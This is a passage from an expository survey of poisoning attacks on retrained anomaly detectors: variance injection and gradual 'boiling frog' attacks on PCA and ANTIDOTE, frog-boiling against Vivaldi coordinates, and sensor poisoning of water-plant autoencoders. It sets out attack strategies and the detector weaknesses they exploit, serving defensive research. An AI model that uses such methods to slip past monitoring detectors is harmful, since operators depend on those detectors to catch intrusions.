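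Such periods may be common, because honest traffic varies. Suppose an attacker sends 50 requests an hour to a server that receives 950 honest ones an hour during the day and 50 an hour for eight hours at night. If a detector refits once a week, about 7% of its training data is poisoned. If it refits every hour, the share is 5% by day but 50% at night, and at 50% even a median's error has no limit.

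## How did a robust traffic detector fare against gradual poisoning?

The previous calculations cover a detector that learns one centre. A real detector usually has to learn how multiple measurements vary together, which gives an attacker more to distort. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) built a robust detector of this kind, also called ANTIDOTE, for a computer network and tested it against poisoned data. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes the experiments in detail, including an attack that grew a little each week.

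### How the original detector works

The traffic came from Abilene, the backbone of the US research network Internet2, which had 12 access points in 2004. A flow is the traffic that enters at one access point and leaves at another, or at the same one, so there are 144 flows. An operator can't easily measure flows but can read the total traffic on each link. Abilene supplied 54 such readings every five minutes, covering both directions of the 15 links between access points and the traffic entering and leaving the network at each point.

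The operator wants to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic until it stops working. A flood adds the same amount of traffic to every link its flow crosses, 4.5 links on average. Each backbone link carries many flows, so the flood may not stand out on any single link.

In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector that combines the readings from all links. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to it, and so on. Honest traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few of these directions, called principal components, account for most of its variation. Four were enough on Abilene. These four span the "normal subspace", and the detector splits each new set of readings into a part that lies in this subspace and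 a leftover part, the residual. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from a formula called the Q-statistic, which assumes residuals follow a normal distribution. Nelson assumes the operator retrains every week on the previous week's readings, after deleting every interval the current detector flagged. This is self-screening with a one-week training window.

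### Hiding a flood with extra variance

PCA treats high-variance directions as normal, much like the singular-value screen that clustered poison defeated. An attacker who plans to flood a flow can send irregular extra traffic along it beforehand. If that traffic varies enough, PCA includes the flow's direction in the normal subspace, and the later flood leaves almost no residual.

Suppose honest traffic varies independently along two perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of 10 units along the fourth component and 2 units along the target flow. A flood of 30 units along the flow adds about 30 units to the residual. Before the flood, the attacker adds θ units to the flow in a randomly chosen half of the week's intervals. This raises the variance along the flow from 4 to 4 + θ²/4, which exceeds the fourth component's variance of 100 once θ passes 19.6. The flow's direction then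 replaces the fourth component, and the flood adds almost nothing to the residual. Adding the extra traffic in every interval would not work, because it would shift the mean without changing the variance.

An attacker could probably flood two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles unnoticed, even without poisoning the data first. Nelson measured how much the residual grows when a flow carries one more unit of traffic. For 99% of flows, the median increase over 24 weeks of clean data was above 1, so a flood would show up clearly, but these two flows had consistently low values.

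For the other flows, the attacker controls one access point and can add traffic there, but can't delay, drop or falsify anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) classes this as a targeted attack on integrity. The experiments compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing about current traffic | A fixed amount in randomly chosen intervals, about half of them |
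| Locally informed | Current traffic on the link where the poison enters | Only when the link is busier than average, and more the busier it is |
| Globally informed | Traffic on every link, including future traffic | An approximately optimal amount for each interval and link |

The locally informed attacker adds (x − α)^θ whenever the link's traffic x exceeds a level α, usually the mean. With θ = 1 and a mean of 100 units, a link that carries 120 gets another 20. This poison rises and falls with the legitimate traffic, so it can tilt the existing components towards the target flow without replacing one.

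The globally informed attacker knows more than any real attacker could and can add poison on any link. Nelson included this case to find the limits of the method. The attacker wants to hide the largest possible flood using a limited amount of extra traffic. The solution to a simplified version of this problem puts all the poison on the links of the target flow, so poisoning a larger flow that shares some of those links doesn't help.

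### One week of poison against plain PCA

The researchers trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the test week's 2,016 intervals, or about 290,000 floods at each level of poisoning. They chose these two weeks because plain PCA missed the fewest floods in them.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues published the first results in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). They reported a miss rate of 4% after training on clean data. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the target flow's links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Later figures differ slightly. Nelson gives 3.67% on clean data and 28% for a locally informed attacker who adds 10%. Rubinstein, in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, describes the increase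 as sevenfold.

When the attacker had global knowledge, 10% extra traffic raised the miss rate to 38%, and about 30% raised it above 90%. An operator would probably notice that much extra traffic, so Nelson considers the locally informed attack a better trade-off for the attacker.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed plain PCA. Nelson compared its miss rate and false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and found that, with 20% extra traffic, it performed close to random guessing on average. Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that using more components did not help either.

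The percentages of extra traffic are shares of volume, whereas the contamination share ε is the fraction of the training data altered. An attacker who adds a little traffic in half of the intervals has altered half of the training data, even if total volume grows by only a few per cent.

### The boiling frog attack

The researchers named their gradual attack "Boiling Frog", after the folk tale about boiling a frog by heating the water slowly. The detector first trains on a clean week. The attacker then sends a small amount of poison and increases it every week by a fixed factor. Because the detector screens its own training data, it accepts whatever poison the previous round made look normal.

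The researchers ran this attack on simulated traffic because the real data changed so much over six months that plain PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without poison. For the simulation, they fitted repeating cycles, from 90 minutes to a week long, to each flow in the real data and added random noise and occasional bursts. The simulated traffic kept the same general pattern from week to week.

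When the attack grew by 5% a week, plain PCA's miss rate rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks. At 15% a week, it passed 70% in the same time, and at 2% it passed 50% after ten weeks. At 1%, 2% and 5% weekly growth, the detector removed only about 5% of the poison before retraining. At 15% it removed much more at first, but after a month of training on the poison it had not removed, it removed no more than in the slower attacks.

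Nelson describes the weekly schedule in two ways that imply different amounts of extra traffic. In one passage the poison grows by the stated factor, and in another the average traffic on the attacked links does. If the link traffic grows by 5% a week, it is 5%, 10.3% and 15.8% above normal in the three weeks, or 31% of a normal week's traffic in total. A one-week attack reaches the same 50% miss rate with about 18%, so the gradual attack would use more poison overall, but the traffic would never rise by more than 5% from one week to the next. If only the poison grows by 5%, the total depends on the starting amount and could be much smaller. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper from the same project, states that gradual attacks greatly reduce the volume of poison, which fits this second possibility better.

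If link traffic is what grows, the attack reaches a 50% miss rate with 15.8% extra traffic in its last week, close to the 18% that a one-week attack needs. Little of the damage would then carry over from earlier weeks, which makes sense because the detector discards each week's data after one round. An old error can survive only through self-screening, as with the moving centroid. Starting slowly would help the attacker mainly by getting the poison past the screen. The comparison is rough because the 18% comes from real traffic and the 15.8% from the simulation.

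### How ANTIDOTE replaces the fragile estimates

ANTIDOTE works like the original detector but uses robust estimates of the centre, the directions and the threshold. It uses the geometric median as the centre.

The detector chooses its directions with PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. Plain PCA searches for the direction along which the data have the largest standard deviation. PCA-GRID instead maximizes the median absolute deviation (MAD), scaled to equal the standard deviation for normally distributed data. An attacker who alters a small share of the intervals can raise the scaled MAD only slightly, but can raise the standard deviation without limit.

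No fast method is known for finding the direction with the largest MAD exactly, so PCA-GRID searches for it approximately:

1. Start with the direction of a single link.
2. Combine the current direction with the direction of one link at a range of evenly spaced angles, and keep the combination with the largest MAD.
3. Do the same for every link, then go through all the links again with a narrower range of angles.
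4. Remove the variation along the resulting direction from the data and search for the next one, until there are enough components.

The threshold also needed replacing. The residuals had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and for PCA-GRID the Q-statistic set the threshold so low that the detector would have flagged far too much honest traffic. ANTIDOTE assumes instead that the squared residuals follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The threshold is

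c + b·ln(1/(2β)),

where c is the median of the squared residuals, b is a measure of their spread computed from their MAD, and β is the share of honest intervals that the operator is willing to flag. For the same median and MAD, the level that one value in a thousand exceeds is 6.0σ above the median under a Laplace distribution and 3.1σ under a normal one.

### ANTIDOTE's results

Nelson's overall measure of a detector was roughly the chance that it gives a randomly chosen flood a larger residual than a randomly chosen honest interval. Without poison, ANTIDOTE scored slightly lower than plain PCA. It scored higher once the attacker added 5% extra traffic, and its lead grew as the attacker added more. With 10% extra traffic, ANTIDOTE did better than plain PCA on most of the 144 flows, and both detectors were close to perfect on the rest.

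Nelson reports that ANTIDOTE's miss rate against the locally informed attacker was about half of plain PCA's at every level of poisoning. With 10% extra traffic, ANTIDOTE missed roughly 14% of floods, still almost four times the rate at which plain PCA missed them on clean data.

The gradual attacks on ANTIDOTE used the locally informed poison with the same four growth rates.

| Weekly growth | Plain PCA, miss rate | Plain PCA, poison removed each week | ANTIDOTE, miss rate | ANTIDOTE, poison removed each week |
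|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises over many weeks | About 5% | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 9% |
| 2% | Above 50% after ten weeks | About 5% | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 9% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | About 5% | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls | Most of it within a few weeks |
| 15% | Above 70% after three weeks | High at first, about 5% after a month | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls | Most of it within a few weeks |

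The fast attacks failed because the robust subspace hardly turned towards the target flow. As the poison grew, its residuals became large enough for ANTIDOTE to flag it and remove it before the next round of training. Plain PCA's subspace had already turned by then, so the same poison left only a small residual.

The slow attacks never produced poison that stood out in this way. ANTIDOTE removed about 9% of it and trained on the other 91%. Its miss rate stayed far below plain PCA's, because a robust estimate limits the effect of poison it can't identify. But the miss rate kept rising slowly and seemed to level off only towards the end.

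### Did anyone design poison against ANTIDOTE?

Only the globally informed attack came from an optimisation, which targeted plain PCA. Of all the attacks, it did the most damage to plain PCA and the least to ANTIDOTE. Nelson acknowledges that it was "not optimized" for the robust detector. The locally informed rule also aims to increase variance, which PCA-GRID doesn't use.

The defence had an advantage because the researchers chose it with the attacks already known. They tried several robust versions of PCA and picked PCA-GRID because it held up best against their poisoning schemes, but they didn't then test attacks adapted to it. Earlier screens for training data had also looked adequate without such a test, until Koh and colleagues designed poison to pass them. Nelson lists the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, though he thinks that complete failure is unlikely because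 the detector uses robust estimators.

The simulated traffic also favours the defence. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the easiest case for PCA, so an attack that succeeds there would probably succeed in more realistic conditions. That is a good argument about the attack on plain PCA, but it doesn't apply to ANTIDOTE's success, because a defence that works in the easiest case may fail in a harder one. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found that the original detector was difficult to tune on real traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbones, even without an attacker.

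### What the experiment can show about inliers

Attacks on plain PCA tend to produce outliers because variance depends on the square of the distance from the mean. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 2, an attacker who alters a share p of the intervals by θ units adds p(1 − p)θ² to the variance along the target flow. The table gives the smallest θ that lets the flow replace the fourth component, and the resulting average extra traffic.

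| Share of intervals with extra traffic | Smallest θ against plain PCA | Average extra traffic | Smallest θ against PCA-GRID | Average extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 units | 1.0 units | No amount is enough | – |
| 10% | 33 units | 3.3 units | No amount is enough | – |
| 40% | 20 units | 8.0 units | No amount is enough | – |
| 50% | 19.6 units | 9.8 units | 13.5 units | 6.7 units |

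The most efficient way to fool plain PCA is to send a few very large bursts, limited only by what the weekly screen will accept. The MAD resists this kind of data best. In Nelson's illustration of how poison rotates PCA's first component, some of the poisoned points lie too far from the unpoisoned data to fit on the plot. ANTIDOTE's good results therefore come mostly from poison that a robust method should handle well.

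In the last row of the table, the attacker spreads the poison out by adding θ units to half of the intervals. The median then lies midway between the altered and unaltered groups, and almost every interval is about θ/2 from it. The scaled MAD is about 0.74θ, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.5θ. PCA-GRID therefore accepts the target flow as a normal direction when θ reaches 13.5 units, while plain PCA would need 19.6. In this example, the robust method resists poison of any size until the attacker alters about 48% of the intervals.

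PCA-GRID has a breakdown point of 50%, but an attacker in this network can easily alter half of the data without sending much traffic. Each five-minute interval is one data point, and the attacker can add some traffic to any of them. Altering that share would be difficult for an attacker who could only add new points to a large training set.

The uninformed attacker's random traffic in the experiments was poison of this type. Nelson reports that it remained as effective against ANTIDOTE as before, because any subspace method has trouble telling original data from shifted data when roughly half of the data shift by a constant amount. Its effect was still small compared with what the informed attackers did to plain PCA. But this attacker knew nothing about the traffic, and the researchers did not search for a version that exploits the weakness. The example also assumes, for simplicity, that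 the target flow is independent of the other directions, so it shows how such an attack could work but not how much traffic it would require on Abilene.

The results therefore give no upper limit on the damage from poison designed for the MAD. The slow gradual attacks come closest to inlier poison. In those attacks, ANTIDOTE accepted nearly all of the poison, and its miss rate could reach several times its rate without poisoning.

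### Later work on subspace attacks

*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes the robust detector as resilient to poisoning, as the original study did ten years earlier.

*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) describes a defence against poisoned data for models that predict a number from many measurements. The defence first uses a robust method to recover the low-dimensional subspace of the honest data, then removes suspicious points while fitting the model within that subspace. In the paper's experiments, it worked much better than earlier defences.

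*On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) derives the best attack on ordinary PCA for an adversary who can change the data matrix within a fixed budget. It measures damage by the largest angle between the subspaces that PCA finds before and after the attack. The best attack depends on the budget and on the singular values of the data, which reflect how much the data vary along each component. In the example above, the attacker similarly had to close the gap between standard deviations of 2 and 10. In terms of the original components, the best attack changes only a few entries.

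That analysis covers the non-robust method. No one seems to have published an attack designed against PCA-GRID, so ANTIDOTE's worst-case performance is still unknown.

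## Can poison pass for a genuine change in normal behaviour?

Operators retrain detectors because normal behaviour changes, sometimes by a lot. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes two data sets recorded at different times on the same industrial testbed. Conditions had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. An attacker who can imitate such a change gains a great deal, because the operator will deliberately train the detector to accept the new behaviour.

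### How large a change can 5% poison imitate?

Suppose the operator refits the centre every week on all of that week's data, an attacker supplies 5% of it, and the honest data follow a fixed normal distribution. By the argument about two honest sources behind one data set, the attacker can make these data look exactly like poisoned data from a source that has moved by up to 0.132σ, but no further. For example, the attacker can push the median down by 0.066σ one week and up by 0.066σ the next, so the operator sees a change of 0.132σ although the honest distribution hasn't moved.

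The same limit helps the operator to recognise large genuine changes. If the weekly median moves by 1σ and the attacker never supplies more than 5% of the data, the honest data must have moved by at least 0.87σ. To imitate a larger change, the attacker needs a larger share:

| Change that the attacker can imitate | Share of the data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.13σ | 5% |
| 0.5σ | 16% |
| 1σ | 28% |
| 2σ | 41% |
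| 3σ | 46% |
| Any size | 50% |

These figures are for honest data that are normally distributed. For the server whose readings took only three values, 5% poison could imitate a change of about 0.47σ.

An attacker with only 5% of the data can imitate a larger change if the detector discards honest data, which raises the poison's share of what remains. The same can happen if the detector carries an old error into its next estimate, or relies on a source or period where the attacker supplies most of the data.

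### Genuine changes that start small

Researchers who study data streams call a change in the source of the data "concept drift". In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe a gradual form, in which data come from both the old and the new behaviour for a while and the new one becomes more and more common. At any moment, the data follow the mixture

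(1 − α)·(old behaviour) + α·(new behaviour),

where α rises from 0 to 1. This is the contamination model, with α in place of ε. When α is 5%, an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic and copies the new behaviour produces the same data as the genuine change. No test on those data can tell the two apart.

Waiting often helps distinguish poison from a genuine change. If a genuine change proceeds steadily over 20 weeks, 5% of the data show the new behaviour after one week and half after ten, while the attacker's share stays at 5%. A median mostly ignores the new behaviour until nearly half of the data show it, which protects against the attacker but delays the response to a genuine change. If the new behaviour lies outside the detector's threshold, the false-alarm rate will be close to 50% by the tenth week, and few operators would wait that long.

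Some genuine changes never spread to the majority. If 5% of a company's staff start to use a new program, their traffic may stay at 5% of the total for years, and a robust detector will keep flagging it. An operator who wants to stop those alarms has to accept behaviour that appears in only 5% of the data. The operator needs information from outside the data, such as a record of what the staff installed, to know that the behaviour isn't an attacker's.

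### Drift detectors can discard the evidence

Many systems retrain only when a separate program, a drift detector, signals that the data have changed. Some detectors watch for a rise in the model's errors. Others compare recent data with older data and signal a change if the averages differ too much. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a common two-stage design. When the detector warns of a possible change, the system starts saving recent data in a buffer. If the detector then signals drift, the system replaces the old model with one trained on the buffer.

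A system that discards old data when it detects drift can give an attacker far more weight than their share of the traffic. Suppose a server receives 10,000 readings a week, of which 500 are poison. If the attacker sends all 500 within one hour, about 57 honest readings arrive in the same hour, so the poison makes up 5% of the week's data but 90% of that hour's. If the drift detector reacts to the burst, the system throws away the older, mostly honest data and trains on a buffer that is mostly poison.

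Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish real drift from drift that an attacker simulates. They separate attacks that corrupt individual data points from attacks that inject an entire false behaviour. A false change can make a model adapt unnecessarily, and poison can also slow its adaptation to a real change. In an anomaly detector, slower adaptation would cause more false alarms.

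Korycki and Krawczyk's drift detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a compressed description of the data. If the network becomes worse at reconstructing new data from this description, the data have probably changed. The training procedure limits how strongly corrupted points can affect the network. Korycki and Krawczyk report that the detector was highly robust in experiments on fully and partially labelled data streams. This kind of protection should work best against poison that fits neither the old behaviour nor any plausible new one. It can't distinguish poison from a genuine change when the poison copies what such a change would look like.

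### The frog-boiling attack on network coordinates

Network coordinate systems, which estimate travel times on the internet, provide the clearest example of small false changes adding up. Such a system gives every computer, or node, a position in an imaginary space. The distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel from one node to the other and back. File-sharing programs such as Vuze have used these predictions to find nearby computers to download from without timing messages to all of them.

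In a system called Vivaldi, nodes find their positions as if springs connected them:

1. A node contacts a peer and measures how long the reply takes.
2. The peer's reply includes its own position and an estimate of its own error.
3. If the two positions are farther apart than the measured time, the node moves towards the peer. If they are too close together, it moves away.

The nodes repeat this indefinitely because travel times keep changing. A dishonest peer can report any position, so others had proposed defences that reject suspicious updates. In 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues tested one of these defences in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, using about 400 computers on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. Each node contacted a random peer every ten seconds and kept up to 32 neighbours.

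The defence used two outlier filters. One compared a peer's reported error, the change in its position since its last report, and its travel time with averages over the last 64 updates. The other used five similar variables recorded over the node's whole lifetime, including the node's own recent movement. Each filter accepted an update only if its values fell within an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) defined by earlier data. A node used only accepted updates to compute its position and extend the filters' history, so the filters compared new updates with ones they had already accepted.

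The attackers targeted only some of the nodes. Each attacking node first reported a position close to the victim's, then shifted that reported position by 2 milliseconds at every later contact, always towards the same distant point. When attackers made up 5% of all nodes, the median relative error in predicted travel times was 57% after 14 hours, compared with 11% without an attack. In those 14 hours, a victim contacted each attacking node only about ten times.

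The speed of the attack is less certain. Chan-Tin and colleagues give an error of 0.28 after two hours with 5% attackers. But in their detailed results, with 11% attackers and the same step, the error didn't rise for the first four hours and was 0.25 after about six. With larger steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds, the damage began after two hours.

*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, 2011), a longer version of the study, added larger steps and two more defences. With 11% attackers, a step of 10 milliseconds produced an error of 0.6 after 16 hours. Steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds produced only 0.4, and a step of 250 milliseconds failed. An attacker therefore needs a step small enough to pass the filter but large enough to have an effect, and a wide range of sizes worked here.

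One of the added defences uses a Kalman filter to predict how large a peer's error should be, and rejects updates that differ too much from the prediction. Nodes trusted by the operator work out the filter's settings by contacting only one another. In the other defence, Veracity, seven witnesses check each reported position. At least four must find that the position predicts the travel time to that peer with an error below 0.4. Seven randomly chosen nodes then check whether accepting the update would change the receiving node's average error by more than 20%.

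Against these two defences, the attackers tried to split the network by pushing half of the nodes one way and half the other. The researchers measured the split by dividing the average distance from a node to the centre of the opposite group by its distance to the centre of its own group. A ratio of 1 means there is no split.

| Defence | Attackers' share of nodes | Step (ms) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
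| Two outlier filters | 5% | 2 | Median error of 0.57 after 14 hours |
| Kalman filter, 8% trusted nodes | 20% | 10 | Ratio of 2.2, median error almost unchanged |
| Veracity | 15% | 15 | Ratio of 3 and still rising, no check failed |

The Kalman filter result came from a simulation, and the other two from PlanetLab. In the simulation, the network split, but the median error showed no sign of it.

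### What made the attack possible

The two outlier filters limited how fast a position could change, but not how far it could move in total. They measured the change in a peer's position since its last report, and no variable tracked the change since the day before. A peer that moves 2 milliseconds at each contact therefore passes as easily after 100 steps as after one. Small shifts can accumulate in the same way when an operator adds each week's estimated change to a running total.

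The attackers could also influence what the filters treated as normal. Chan-Tin and colleagues explain that network conditions vary widely, so a node has to accept some updates and judge them by recent history. An attacker who supplies part of that history can slowly widen the range of updates that the node accepts.

Honest nodes then spread the error. In Kloft and Laskov's theory, an attacker can move the estimate only so far because honest points stay centred on the original centre and pull the estimate back. In a coordinate system, an honest node that an attacker has misled reports its wrong position to its peers. Those peers move a little too, so they pull the misled node back less strongly. The share of misleading updates can therefore be much larger than the attackers' 5%. Honest nodes still had some effect. When the researchers split a network protected by outlier filters, neither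 half reached the position the attackers had chosen for it.

Two other conditions helped the attackers. Nodes didn't share information about their peers, so an attacker could give each victim different false information. And in many peer-to-peer systems, one machine can pose as many nodes, so an attacker can easily control even 20% of them.

The trusted nodes in the Kalman filter test didn't prevent the split. They supplied the filter's settings and answered some requests, but made up only 8% of the nodes, and ordinary nodes got most of their updates from one another. Chan-Tin and colleagues conclude that outlier detection can't secure network coordinates. The evidence supports this for systems that keep adjusting old positions using reports that nobody can fully check. It doesn't extend to a detector that computes a robust centre from a completely new and mostly honest window each time,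 because no old error carries over.

### Poisoning the sensors of a water plant

An industrial control system runs a physical process such as water treatment. A controller reads sensors and operates pumps and valves. If an attacker takes over a water-level sensor and reports that a full tank is nearly empty, the controller will keep filling it until it overflows. A detector that compares the sensors with one another should raise an alarm, so the attacker may first try to train it to treat such readings as normal.

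Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied this attack on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal readings reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raised an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeded 20% of the range of the sensor's normal readings. The operator regularly retrained the detector, using only data that had raised no alarm.

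The attacker knew everything about the detector and could replace any reading from the captured sensor, but the controller and the detector received the same false values. In the simpler of two methods, the attacker tried false readings partway between normal behaviour and the planned attack. If a step raised an alarm, the attacker tried a smaller one. Otherwise, the detector learned from it and the attacker continued from there. The other method worked backwards through the training calculations to find how each change in the poison would affect the finished network. It took up to about 50 times as long per step, but it usually hid larger attacks.

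On artificial wave-shaped signals, the attacker had more success with false readings inside the signal's usual range than with readings above its peak. In one test, hiding an attack of 0.4 on a signal that ranged from −1 to 1 took more poisoned data than original training data. The amount of poison needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the attack and also increased with the size of the training set.

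The researchers then used SWaT, a data set from a small working water treatment plant in Singapore that includes recorded attacks. Ten of these attacks suited the study. Most involved readings far outside the normal range. The researchers could not hide any of the ten at full size, but they could hide four after scaling them down. The sizes below are fractions of the sensor's normal range.

| Attack | Original size | Largest size hidden | Poison sequences needed | Change that stopped it |
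|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16: tank level reported as slowly falling | 0.89 | 0.55 | 2 | Two more sensors |
| 31: tank level reported as low | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0 | Alarm threshold of 0.1 |
| 33: tank level reported as high | 0.58 | 0.40 | 1 | Two more sensors |
| 36: tank level reported as dangerously low | 1.21 | 0.40 | 1 | Two more sensors |

The detector missed the smaller version of attack 31 even without poison, so this result shows that the threshold was too loose and is little evidence about poisoning. With the changes in the last column, the researchers couldn't hide even attacks of size 0.25.

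Kravchik and Shabtai suggest two reasons why the detector was hard to poison. Physical laws relate the sensors' readings, so a false water level has to agree with the flow into the tank. The network was also small, and changing it enough to accept the attack made it raise alarms on normal data. Robust averaging of the captured sensor's readings would not have helped, because the attacker could supply all of them during the poisoning. The other sensors and the older training data kept the model from shifting.

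### A more successful attack on the same plant

The attacker did much better in the 2022 study by Kravchik and colleagues. They tested seven SWaT attacks against detectors that used three or four related sensors, with the attacker controlling only one of those sensors. When the detector processed two consecutive readings at a time, the simpler method hid all seven attacks with 1 to 11 poison sequences. With 30 readings at a time, it hid six attacks but needed 5 to 39 sequences. The more elaborate method hid six attacks with two readings and four with 30.

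Changes to the test probably explain much of the difference. SWaT doesn't record what the true readings would have been during an attack, so the 2022 researchers recreated the attacks by altering normal data. The recreated attacks changed a reading by no more than the width of its normal range. In the earlier test, some false readings were far outside the training data, and one sensor reached 1.81 when its normal maximum was 1. An operator should therefore not rely on the title of the 2020 paper, although its finding that it is hard to teach a detector to accept large, physically implausible changes still seems reasonable.

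The detector's settings also mattered in the later study. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made some attacks fail and raised the amount of poison that others needed. The researchers could lower it to 0.05 on SWaT without any false alarms, so the higher threshold helped the attacker without preventing false alarms.

On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could teach the detector to accept any target except one that the network's final layer couldn't produce. Kravchik and colleagues consider unlimited attacks impractical because normal changes in the process would undo the effect of the poison and a human operator might notice. Genuine drift, which can hide a slow attack, can therefore also hinder it.

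The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. The researchers calculated poison for a detector trained with one method, then used it on detectors trained with two others. Of the 32 poison sets that worked on the first detector, 13 worked with one alternative method and 9 with the other. When the defender used a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the readings, the poison did not hide the attack in any of the 70 tests. It still lowered the detector's error on the attack about as much as it had on the attacker's own model, so an attacker who knew less might have made progress with more poison.

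In a running plant, the controller reacts to false readings, which makes an attack harder in a way that recorded data don't show. Kravchik and colleagues therefore also used a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Its controllers corrected for small and medium changes to a sensor's readings, while large ones triggered safety alarms and shut the plant down at once. Finding an attack that caused damage without being obvious took an extensive search, and the same false reading could have different effects at slightly different times. Poison that comes close to the final attack may also shut the plant down before the detector has learned to accept it.

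### Slow changes that a fixed detector misses

A slow change can go unnoticed even if the detector never learns from it. Hong (2026) tested this in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, using four simulated walking or running robots. Each had a "world model", a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. Hong added a growing error to the readings and checked whether three types of detector detected the rise in the model's prediction errors.

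Hong's experiment tests drift detection and doesn't measure poisoning. The model and the record of its normal errors stayed fixed during the test, so the added error never entered any training data.

When the error grew steadily, almost no runs raised an alarm until its growth rate passed a threshold, above which almost all did. This threshold lay between 0.0001 and 0.012 units per time step, depending on the robot and the detector's settings, and a larger world model hardly changed it. Each run had only 700 steps after the drift began, so an error growing by 0.0001 per step reached only 0.07. A fixed detector that ran for longer would probably catch many of the slower drifts, because the total error would keep growing while its definition of normal stayed the same.

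None of the detectors detected an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, even at the largest size tested, 0.5. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling over each cycle. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors monitored squared errors, which are never negative. Comparing the wave with the steady drift at equal settings is also uneven. At 0.01, the drift reaches 7 by the end of a run while the wave never exceeds 0.01, so it isn't surprising that only the drift stood out.

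One robot, a one-legged hopper, often fell over before the detector raised an alarm. At one drift rate, it fell after an average of 25 steps, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data to react. A detector can therefore react too late even to a change large enough for it to detect.

Slow, steady drift could be more dangerous than it was in Hong's test if the detector also retrained on data that raised no alarm, because the total change might then never become large enough to notice.

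## Does a bound on the estimate bound what a targeted attacker gains?

Robust statistics limits the error of an estimated centre, but an attacker planning a particular intrusion cares whether the retrained detector flags that one input. Depending on the detector, the error in the centre may control whether the input is flagged or have almost nothing to do with it.

### From the centre to the verdict

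Suppose a detector flags any input more than r from its estimated centre m, and a robust estimator guarantees that m lies within b of the true centre c. The detector then flags every input farther than r + b from c, whatever poison the attacker sends, but it may miss inputs between r and r + b from c. For a median with 5% poison, a known σ and r = 3σ, this unprotected band runs from 3σ to 3.066σ.

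A narrow band can be enough for an attacker, who can try several variants of an intrusion and use one that falls inside it. The exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. The median's band is 0.022 radii wide, too narrow for any of them, but it grows to 0.087 radii if the operator also has to estimate the spread, which would let the nearest exploits through.

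For this kind of detector, a bound on the centre also bounds the attacker's gain, up to the width of the band. This holds only because the detector classifies every input by its distance from the centre.

### A cluster that walks away from the data

Normal behaviour often forms several groups, such as daytime and night-time traffic, and a single centre and radius describe these badly. An operator may prefer a detector that estimates how common readings are around each point and flags inputs where readings are rare. A kernel density estimate is a standard way to do this. It puts a small bell curve on every training point and averages the curves.

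Suppose the honest data follow N(0,1). The small bell curves have a width of 0.25σ, and the detector accepts an input if the estimated density there exceeds 0.0044, the density of N(0,1) at 3σ. Without poison, it behaves almost exactly like a 3σ rule.

An attacker now places 0.5% of the training data at a single point on the edge, at 3σ. At a distance of d standard deviations from that point, the cluster alone adds a density of

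0.005 · φ(d/0.25) / 0.25 ≈ 0.0080 · e^(−8d²).

This exceeds 0.0044 for any d up to about 0.27, so after retraining the detector accepts readings up to 3.27σ. In the next round the attacker puts the cluster at 3.27σ, and retraining moves the edge to 3.54σ. After ten rounds the edge has moved about 2.7σ, to 5.7σ. Only about one honest reading in 170 million would be that high, but the detector now accepts an intrusion there.

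This is an illustration worked out on paper, not an experiment. It assumes that:

- the training set is so large that chance plays no part;
- the honest data don't change, and neither do the density threshold and the kernel width;
- each round's training set contains only that round's accepted data;
- the attacker knows the detector and can place points exactly;
- nobody inspects the accepted data for new clusters.

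It also leaves out honest readings near the edge, which would add about 0.15σ to the total, nearly all in the first three rounds. The result depends on the cluster's share of the data as follows.

| Cluster's share of the data | Step per round | Distance after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | None, once away from the honest data | – |
| 0.3% | 0.10σ | 1.0σ |
| 0.5% | 0.27σ | 2.7σ |
| 1% | 0.40σ | 4.0σ |
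| 5% | 0.60σ | 6.0σ |

When the poisoned share is below about 0.28%, the density is too low even at the cluster's own position, so the attack stalls. Above that, a larger share helps surprisingly little. Raising it from 0.5% to 5% only a little more than doubles the attack's speed.

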